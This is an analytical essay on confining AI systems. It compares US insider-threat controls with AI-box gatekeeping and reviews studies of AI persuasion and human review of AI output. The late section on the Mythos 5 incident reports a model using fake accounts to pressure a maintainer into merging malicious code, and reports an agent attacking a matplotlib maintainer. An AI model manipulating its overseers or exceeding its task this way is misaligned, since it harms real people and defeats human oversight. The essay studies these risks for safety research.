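Developers who isolate an AI system still have to keep their own people from taking things out of it. The US government has been trying to do this on its classified networks since Manning's leaks, so its results test whether better controls would solve the problem. The record only partly supports the view of some people that the government has succeeded. For example, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, urged officials to handle AI models on classified networks as they have "successfully done" with human insiders.

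### The 2011 order

President Obama responded to Manning's leaks by signing an executive order on October 7, 2011. *Executive Order 13587* (2011) required every agency with access to classified networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had one year to write minimum standards for these programs.

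The order also made the secretary of defense and the NSA director jointly responsible for technical standards for classified networks across the government. Nine months later, Snowden began his mass downloads at the NSA.

Snowden's leak is weaker evidence against the order than it looks, because the task force's standards came out in November 2012, four months after he began copying files, and most agencies had barely begun to apply them. Still, he kept copying for about another six months, and nothing in the new programs stopped him. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence later gave the main intelligence agencies until October 2014 to apply the standards fully on their most sensitive networks.

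Officials knew that some agencies had more developed insider threat programs than others. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, in written answers after the March 2011 Senate hearing, Stone called the programs at the FBI and CIA "robust", listed the NSA among agencies whose programs were still "maturing", and admitted that other agencies lagged.

### What the NSA did after Snowden

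In June 2013 the NSA began a set of security measures called "Secure the Net", which eventually numbered 40. They included two-person control of transfers to removable media, which the House committee thought would have stopped Snowden. The NSA's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had finished 34. Four were still unfinished in August 2016, more than three years after Snowden's first disclosures.

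Completed security measures were not always effective. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven measures, which auditors checked at four sites.

| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into levels of access | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove rights they did not need | Effective |
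| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done. Three of the four sites had unlocked server racks. |
| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly done. Some high-risk users did not have to. |
| Use software to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective. The number rose. |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective. The number rose. |

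The last two failures came partly from bad counting. Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA kept its list of privileged users in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce for the auditors. It then removed many people's privileges, made them reapply and treated the new total as a reduction, without a reliable earlier figure for comparison. It did much the same with transfer agents, whose original list had become corrupted in the months before the breach. The agency marked both measures complete, and the numbers of privileged users and transfer agents then rose.

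According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, a senior NSA technology official said that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently, that no security measure is a "silver bullet", and that its progress in a short time was "a good news story".

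The auditors chose these seven measures because they seemed riskiest, so the other 33 may have gone better. Two-person control of removable media was not among the seven, and the public record doesn't show how well it worked. But an agency that doesn't know how many people can move files off its network can't easily tell whether it has reduced the risk. An AI developer should find it much easier to count those people.

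### Two more large thefts

In August 2016, the same week the auditors finished, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a computer specialist who had worked for contractors at several agencies, including the NSA. He had been taking classified material home since the late 1990s. Pistillo and colleagues noted that insiders have kept paper documents and digital media at home and in their vehicles, as Martin did. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was classified.

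Martin reportedly came to the NSA's attention when Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, told the agency that he had sent its researchers odd messages. Prosecutors did not show that he had given the material to anyone. He pleaded guilty to one count of keeping it and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. He had kept taking material home for three years after Snowden's disclosures, while the NSA was introducing the new measures.

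Joshua Schulte's theft was closer to Snowden's. Schulte was a CIA programmer with administrator's rights on a network where the agency built hacking tools. In April 2016 he copied backup files from it. The CIA learned of the loss in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material.

That October, a CIA task force investigating the leak reported that users had shared administrator passwords, and that the network had no effective controls on removable media and no monitoring of what users did. The task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken, but estimated it at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also warned that if he had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the CIA might still not know they were gone. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the leak and other crimes.

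This happened at one of the two agencies whose programs Stone had called robust. It supports the complaint that agencies did not apply the controls everywhere, but it is little evidence of how well the controls work, because this network lacked them. In its September 2016 review, the House committee noted a similar gap, citing a report the CIA's inspector general had issued the month before. The CIA did not yet require users to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a physical token.

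### Printouts, notes and photographs

The later cases look different. Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed one report about Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 election and mailed it to the news outlet *The Intercept*. When the outlet asked the government about the document, the NSA checked its records and found that six people had printed it, of whom only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her on June 3, 2017, 25 days after she printed the report. She received 63 months in prison.

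Abraham Lemma, a contractor who administered computers for the State Department and other agencies, had much broader access. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), he passed dozens of highly classified documents, notes and photographs to senior Ethiopian officials from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023. The State Department said it found signs of his activity during a security review begun that spring after another leak. He pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026, and agreed to a sentence of 10 to almost 22 years.

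David Slater, a retired Army officer, attended classified briefings as a civilian employee of US Strategic Command. Between February and April 2022 he passed secret details about the war in Ukraine to someone overseas through an online dating platform, according to *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, from the Air Force's investigative service, AFOSI. Controls on printers or disc drives could not have prevented this, because he did not need to copy a document.

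Jack Teixeira's leak prompted the State Department's review. He was an airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Starting in 2022, he shared secrets with a small group on Discord, an online chat service. At first he typed them out, and later he posted photographs from the hundreds of documents he had printed. The FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023, a week after newspapers reported that the documents were circulating online. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

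Teixeira's superiors had earlier chances to stop him. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. They told him to stop, but some deliberately withheld the full story from security officials. The inspector general thought a proper report would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The response was also inadequate in Snowden's case, after a colleague noticed his overfull drive and asked him about it.

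Asif Rahman was a CIA analyst with access to top-secret material. On October 17, 2024, he printed two documents about an ally's military plans, took them out of his workplace, photographed them and sent the pictures to others, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. The documents were on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him on November 12 as he arrived for work, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

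The arrest was quick only when measured from the release of the documents that reached the public. Rahman had copied at least 15 documents on three occasions that year and carried them out in a backpack, according to FFXnow's *Ex-CIA staffer and Vienna resident sentenced for sharing top secret information*. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* pointed out that his plea agreement revealed earlier leaks that the public had not known about.

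### The insider threat employee with a notepad

Nathan Laatsch's case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that monitoring deters leaks. According to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026), he was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, where he helped monitor the agency's systems for the kind of misconduct he later committed.

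In early 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it secrets. He wrote that he found the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing", according to court records reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026). The FBI heard about the offer in March, and an agent began writing to him, posing as the foreign government.

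According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*, Laatsch then copied classified text onto a notepad at his desk for about three days and carried the notes out. On May 1 he left a thumb drive of typed documents in a park, where FBI agents collected it. Two weeks later he began copying again, this time hiding the folded notes in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on May 29. No foreign government received anything. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and the court has set his sentencing for January 27, 2027.

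Laatsch presumably knew more than most employees about what the monitoring could detect, and he chose a method that leaves no record of copying. He gave himself away by emailing a government that apparently did not want his help, and it is unclear what would have exposed him otherwise.

The government has since accused a systems administrator, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, of using both printouts and handwriting to copy classified information. The main account, an FBI agent's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that on October 28, 2025, he took screenshots of a top-secret report, pasted them into an unmarked Word document and printed it. Three days later the *Washington Post* quoted three of the report's four closing points, but not the one his screenshot had cut off. This suggests that the agency's records preserved exactly what he had copied.

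By January 6, 2026, someone was watching the Pentagon contractor closely enough to count the pages he tore from a notepad. The FBI arrested him two days later and found a classified report in a lunch box in his car. He had allegedly already sent information from that report to a reporter, and the *Post* published some of it the next day. A grand jury indicted him that month on five counts of unlawfully transmitting classified information and one of unlawfully keeping it (Associated Press, *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*, 2026).

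### Smaller leaks

Manning, Snowden, Martin and Schulte took data in bulk. In the later cases, the known totals range from one report to a few hundred documents. The controls are probably part of the reason. A leaker who can't write to a disc has to print, photograph or copy by hand, and all three are slow. Someone who copied 20 one-page documents a day by hand would need about 200 years to reach the 1.5 million that Snowden allegedly took.

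The change also has other possible explanations. A person who wants to publicize one report or help one foreign government doesn't need a million files. Careful, small-scale copying is also not new. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba until 2001, memorized documents at work and typed them up at home. There are also so few cases that one undiscovered theft like Schulte's would change the pattern.

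Smaller leaks are not necessarily less harmful. Prosecutors said Rahman's disclosures may have briefly delayed an Israeli strike on Iran, according to The Intercept. An FBI official said Ethiopian officials used Lemma's information in military operations.

Restricting insiders to pen and paper, like limiting outgoing data, would protect an AI system's model weights but not a password or a dangerous instruction, since either would fit on one page.

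### Faster arrests, but not clearly earlier detection

The table below compares how long the leakers were active before their arrest with how soon the arrest followed the first outside sign of trouble, such as a news article.

| Leaker | First known removal to arrest | First outside sign | Outside sign to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Almost 5 months | Lamo's report | About 5 days |
| Snowden | Never arrested. He named himself after about 11 months. | His failure to return from leave | None |
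| Martin | Almost 20 years | Messages to Kaspersky researchers | About 2 weeks |
| Schulte | About 16 months | Publication by WikiLeaks | Over 5 months, at first on another charge |
| Winner | 25 days | A news outlet's inquiry | 4 days |
| Lemma | About 2 years | None known | None known |
| Teixeira | More than a year | News reports | 7 days |
| Rahman | Months | Documents on social media | 25 days |
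| Laatsch | About a month | His offer to a foreign government | At least 2 months |
| Perez-Lugones (alleged) | 72 days | A newspaper article | 69 days |

Once a leak becomes public, investigators can often find the source within weeks. Records of who opened and printed a document help a great deal, especially when only a few people did. But the Army confined Manning within days of Lamo's report in 2010, so even this speed is not clearly an improvement.

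Catching a leak before any information gets out is harder. Lemma's case is the only one here in which an agency's own checks seem to have raised the alarm, and doing so took about two years and a special review. Laatsch's case ended better than most because the FBI controlled both deliveries, but it began with a tip.

Identifying a leaker quickly is less useful to an AI developer than to the government. It may deter the next leaker, but the developer cannot take back a copy of the model weights that is already running on someone else's computers.

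### Leaks that nobody can count

None of this gives a success rate for the controls. Takai and Ferguson argued in 2011 that simply knowing about the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief", according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is plausible, though Laatsch's case shows that it does not deter everyone. The number of people it has deterred is unknown, because someone who considers leaking and decides against it leaves no trace.

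Counts of known leaks also leave out undetected ones, so they depend on both how many leaks happen and what share come to light. The public would learn of two leaks if ten happened and 20 percent came to light, or if four happened and half came to light. A rise in known cases could therefore mean that security has become worse or that detection has improved.

The known cases are also an unusual sample, because leaks to the press or on social media tend to become known, while a spy and the government that receives the files both want to keep the theft secret. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledged that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of success.

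The public record can also understate how well the controls work. An agency whose software catches an employee on the first attempt may remove the person's access rather than prosecute, partly because a trial could expose secrets or reveal how the software works. Some of the controls' best results may therefore never become public. The record can show that particular controls were missing and that some leakers got around others, but it can't show what share of attempts the controls stop.

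### The cost of watching everyone

How much the monitoring costs is mostly secret. Officials blacked out the amount that Congress added for insider threat detection in 2014, but not the requirement that agencies spend 60 percent of it on detection and 40 percent on continuous evaluation, which means checking on cleared employees all the time instead of once every several years. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with the damage from Snowden's leaks and would eventually spend billions. Preventing one such leak could therefore save more than even expensive monitoring costs.

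Besides costing money, monitoring software will flag mostly innocent people, because leakers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 500,000 users leak in a year, and that the software flags all five along with one in every thousand loyal users. Investigators would then have about 505 people to look into, 99 percent of them innocent. For a box with ten gatekeepers, the same software would flag an innocent person about once a century. Monitoring gatekeepers closely should therefore be much less of a burden, although their normal work may look strange enough to set off more alarms.

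Critics also object that the programs can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. The 2011 order prohibits the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. This rule is hard to follow because an employee collecting evidence of misconduct may look much like one collecting files to leak. Senator Chuck Grassley worried that the programs could be used to crack down on whistleblowers. When Senate staff asked the FBI in 2014 how its program would avoid this, its officials reportedly walked out of the briefing after about ten minutes.

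During the Perez-Lugones investigation, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, one of the reporters on the *Post* articles, and sought her phone and computers. She had written that hundreds of government employees had contacted her, many about matters unrelated to national security. Some of them may now hesitate to speak to a reporter even about things they can lawfully discuss.

Defenders of the programs can answer that the law protects disclosures to Congress and to inspectors general, and that the House committee routinely receives them. These channels work only if employees trust them and somebody acts on the reports. Manning said that when she raised the Iraqi police detentions, an officer told her to drop it.

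A gatekeeper could face the same choice if a model's output showed that its developer was hiding a serious danger. A developer that monitors its gatekeepers closely also needs to give them someone independent to report concerns to. Otherwise an honest gatekeeper with a real concern has to keep quiet or leak.

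## Whether a model can talk a gatekeeper into acting for it

Monitoring and two-person rules mostly target people who decide for themselves to leak. A confined model might also talk a gatekeeper into leaking, as human players sometimes did in the AI-box games, but those games don't measure how well a real model would do. Researchers have since measured how well models change people's minds, and there are a few cases outside the laboratory in which a model's text moved someone to act or failed to.

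### Models against champion debaters

The most useful measurements come from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they put their plans on record before collecting any data.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The other party was either an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

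The best human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online. The models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

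Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. This is the most worrying result because a gatekeeper also starts out opposed to releasing the model.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured real donations. They hired 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a model gave about 21 pence more, an increase just over three times as large. This shows that a model can change what people do as well as what they say they think, but giving away a few pence is a much smaller step than breaking a rule at work.

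Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

This doesn't reassure us much if a gatekeeper can act the same day. A developer could require a wait between the decision to release something and the release, so that the gatekeeper has time to reconsider. But nobody measured the effect in the weeks just after the conversations, so we can't tell from the results how long the wait should be.

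### What a slow, narrow channel would change

The second experiment tried two ways to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the models still beat them by 4.1 points.

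Making the models' replies shorter and slower worked much better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

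The likely reason is that the models had been persuading people by making many factual claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive the group was. Accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when a partner had made many false claims.

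This suggests that limiting an AI box to short, slow messages would remove much of the model's advantage over human persuaders. The model would still not be harmless, because a restricted model was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the people who won AI-box games also had to type at human speed.

Persuading a gatekeeper also takes very little text. About six replies of 55 words come to roughly 350 words, or around two kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a day, which would protect model weights for centuries, still allows several hundred such conversations daily. Developers would therefore need a separate, much tighter limit on the text a gatekeeper reads.

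Even limiting the length and speed of conversations might only delay persuasion. Three slow conversations contain about as many claims as one fast one, and a gatekeeper might talk to the same model every day for a year. It isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues left that question for later work. They also restricted length and speed together, so a developer can't tell from the result which matters more.

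Participants also rated the slowed models about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for how much they had learned and for the strength of the arguments. The facts that make a model persuasive are often the ones that make it useful, so it would be hard to make a model less persuasive without making it less useful.

Keeping the model from learning about its gatekeepers, as Babcock and colleagues suggested, may help less than people expect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran an earlier study of 19 models and more than 76,000 participants. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, tailoring messages to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect, while telling models to emphasize facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. A model that had worked with the same few people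 for months would know far more about them than these models knew about strangers, so hiding personal details still seems sensible, but it shouldn't be the main defense.

Training made more difference to persuasiveness than model size did. Further training on examples of successful persuasion brought a small, freely available model up to the level of much larger ones, so a developer can't assume that a small model is a poor persuader.

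### When the model argues for the wrong answer

Unlike political questions, a gatekeeper's decision often has a right answer, because the output is either safe or not. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion on questions with right answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

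| Answer the partner argued for | Chose it with the model | Chose it with a paid human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

The model's advantage was about three times larger when it was misleading people. This may be partly because people often find the right answer without help, which leaves a persuader less to add. The 45.7 percent figure overstates how many people the model fooled, because some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway.

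These participants were slightly closer to gatekeepers than those who discussed politics. They knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful", and they lost money when they trusted bad advice. They avoided the wrong answer more than half the time, but a gatekeeper who approved 46 percent of a model's harmful outputs would be a weak barrier.

Liu and colleagues also found that the size of the effect depended on the model, and that the model became less persuasive over repeated interactions while the human persuaders did not. They thought participants complied less after seeing that the AI was unreliable. If so, gatekeepers might become harder to fool with experience, but about half the advice in the quiz was wrong by design, which gave participants plenty of reason to become suspicious. A confined model that gave good answers for a year would give its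 gatekeepers no such reason, and might become more persuasive as they came to rely on it.

A gatekeeper could also get advice from a second model. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that such advice cut the rate of successful manipulation from 65.4 percent to 30.4 percent among 120 participants. The scenarios included deciding whether to give a coding program access to personal files.

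### Lemoine, and the users who came after him

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe LaMDA was sentient, is the clearest case of a model's text leading an insider to break the rules. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality after he took his concerns outside the company. He then published a long conversation with LaMDA, and Google fired him in July. He told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it.

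The case is relevant to a boxed AI because the program produced a request and a person with access carried it out. However, Lemoine published only conversations, not the model itself, and there is no evidence that anybody had trained LaMDA to win people over. His colleagues at Google did not follow him, although many of them could also talk to the program.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. If gatekeepers were like ordinary users, a team of ten would have about a 1.5 percent chance of including someone who shows these signs. Gatekeepers might be less prone to attachment because developers could screen them, or more prone because they would spend their working days with the model.

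In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some of them describing the change as the loss of a friend, and within days the company restored access for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users' feelings changed what a developer did with a model, without any campaign by the model itself. A gatekeeper with that kind of attachment to an AI could be a problem even if the AI made no clever argument.

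### The maintainer who refused

In the experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. A case from July 2026 is better evidence of whether a model might try to persuade someone without being told to.

AISI tested how well seven models could break into small practice networks. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

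In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, but its maintainers decide which ones to accept, so their job is a lot like a gatekeeper's. The model submitted its code and then used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

The maintainer did not give way, but had some help from a member of the public who had become suspicious and opened the code on an isolated system. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that this person warned the maintainers, and that the model was still pressing them when it reached AISI's text limit for the run. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the model complained to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

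This result is encouraging because the maintainer refused without any special training for AI systems, but it is a single case and a fairly easy one. Software developers already know that strangers sometimes submit malicious code, and once somebody had run this code, there was little left to dispute. AISI warned that in several of the cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" instead of a technical barrier.

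Fake accounts would also be less useful to a confined model. They work because a maintainer can't see who is behind them, whereas a gatekeeper knows that every message comes from the same system. The model could not invent a second opinion, so it would have to persuade a real second approver, who may have the same blind spots as the first.

The case is more worrying as evidence of what a model may be inclined to do. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Its task was to retrieve a piece of data, and its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. That mistake does not fully explain its conduct, because AISI found similar behavior in some runs with correct instructions. Anthropic has described another case of a model acting against a reviewer, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, to make him reverse his rejection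 of its code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later replayed the July run in a simulation, where the model could not reach anyone (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample, although when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The attacks became much less frequent only when the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

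Five of the other six models in that comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answer about whether manipulating its gatekeeper would be wrong to predict whether it would do so.

According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays from early points in the run, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays. Newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. They may be better behaved, but AISI pointed out that newer Anthropic models also state more often that they are in a test, which may be why they hold back.

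The gatekeeper of a confined model would be in much the same position as the maintainer, since both stand in the way of a persistent model trying to finish its task. These results suggest that developers should try to catch manipulation at the start and should not give a confined model tasks it can finish only by getting around a person.

### From online volunteers to a trained gatekeeper

None of these experiments tested a current model against a trained gatekeeper with orders to refuse. Gatekeepers in the AI-box games had such orders, but a person played the AI. The persuasion studies did use current models, but on participants who hadn't been told to refuse.

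A trained gatekeeper would probably do better than an online volunteer. The gatekeeper would have a duty to resist, which the volunteers lacked, and would know that the model might be trying to manipulate them. The volunteers also had little to lose by changing their minds.

The size of this advantage is hard to guess, and two of its likely sources, knowing the subject and knowing that an AI is writing, look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). They also cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Such knowledge may therefore offer less protection than a firm rule against discussing release at all.

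An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to how often somebody would break a rule. Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to release the model runs from 0 to 100, and they act only above 90. A conversation that adds 13 points would not lead a gatekeeper who starts at 5 to release the model, but it would lead one who starts at 80 to do so. The risk depends on how many gatekeepers start close to 90, which careful selection and training should reduce, and on whether repeated conversations can move the others toward it, which the experiments don't settle.

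Researchers could test this fairly directly. They could train people, pay them well to keep a model confined, instruct the model to get out of a simulated box, and count how many gatekeepers release it over several weeks. Proving that the release rate is low would take many conversations. If conversations are independent, ruling out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 conversations without a single release, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Both are feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues ran almost 19,000 conversations. The test would still miss a model that behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested.

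Such an experiment would also test only the easier half of the job, which is refusing to release the model. A gatekeeper can do that by following a fixed rule, whatever the model writes. But they can't refuse everything if the box is to be useful. When the model explains why a new design or a piece of code is safe to use, the explanation may well be true, and being able to resist persuasion won't help the gatekeeper determine whether it is.

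## Whether an honest gatekeeper can check what the model produces

A gatekeeper who follows every rule and resists every attempt at persuasion can still approve something harmful because there is too much output to read, because they approve it out of habit, or because they don't understand it. Hiring more readers helps with volume, but not if none of them would recognize the flaw. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people already review large amounts of AI output before using it.

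### More code than anyone can read

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. From July through September, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes the same comparison from the updated filing.

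If each engineer's code still got the same total review time, each line would get about 2.2 percent of the time it got in 2024. Reviewers could instead read one line in 45 as carefully as before, but they would then miss a flaw in a single random line about 98 percent of the time. Engineers probably spend more time reviewing now that they write less, but even if reviewing grew from a tenth of the working day to all of it, each line would get less than a quarter of its former time.

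These figures are rough because lines of code differ a lot in how much reading they need. Montoro points out that the filing does not define a contribution or explain how much of the code is used without human changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the increase for a typical engineer at eight times in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A few very heavy users can pull up an average, so the two figures may not be comparable. An eightfold increase would still leave only an eighth of the time to read each line.

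*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a business software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that somebody normally reviews first. The company reached the target ten months later, when about 90 percent of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

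The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes afterward, which is good evidence that lighter review need not lead to more ordinary bugs. Similarly, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports mostly insignificant differences between the bug rates of AI-written and human-written pull requests. But these measures only count flaws that somebody later found, so we can learn little from them about a model that is trying to get something past the reviewer.

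Public projects get even less human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. GitHub handled about a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, enough to match the 2025 total in less than four weeks.

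The developer of an AI box could avoid this by limiting the output to what the gatekeepers can read. Suppose a gatekeeper can carefully read 200 lines an hour. Ten gatekeepers reading for five hours each would get through 10,000 lines a day. That might be enough for a research project, but not for a company that wants the model to write most of its software. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

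### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

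A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about.

Anthropic tested the habit more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 percent of the same commands regardless of session length.

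The testers would have added very little to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers also caught a smaller share of the commands that the check missed (about 5 percent) than of the whole set, which suggests that pairing a person with a machine can have the same problem as pairing two people who make the same mistakes.

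Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. A gatekeeper who only reviews would probably catch more than 13.6 percent. Still, the decline within a session is a good reason to give gatekeepers short shifts and a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the check let 17 percent through. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the check so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. A human gatekeeper could similarly examine what an output would do before reading the model's argument for it.

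### Trusting advice that is wrong

People also tend to accept automated advice even when they know enough to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which 44 doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered error-free advice, and the other half were offered advice with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy and the second scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

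The doctors resembled trained gatekeepers in some ways. NEJM Clinician notes that all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore the advice. About 70 percent consulted it anyway. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

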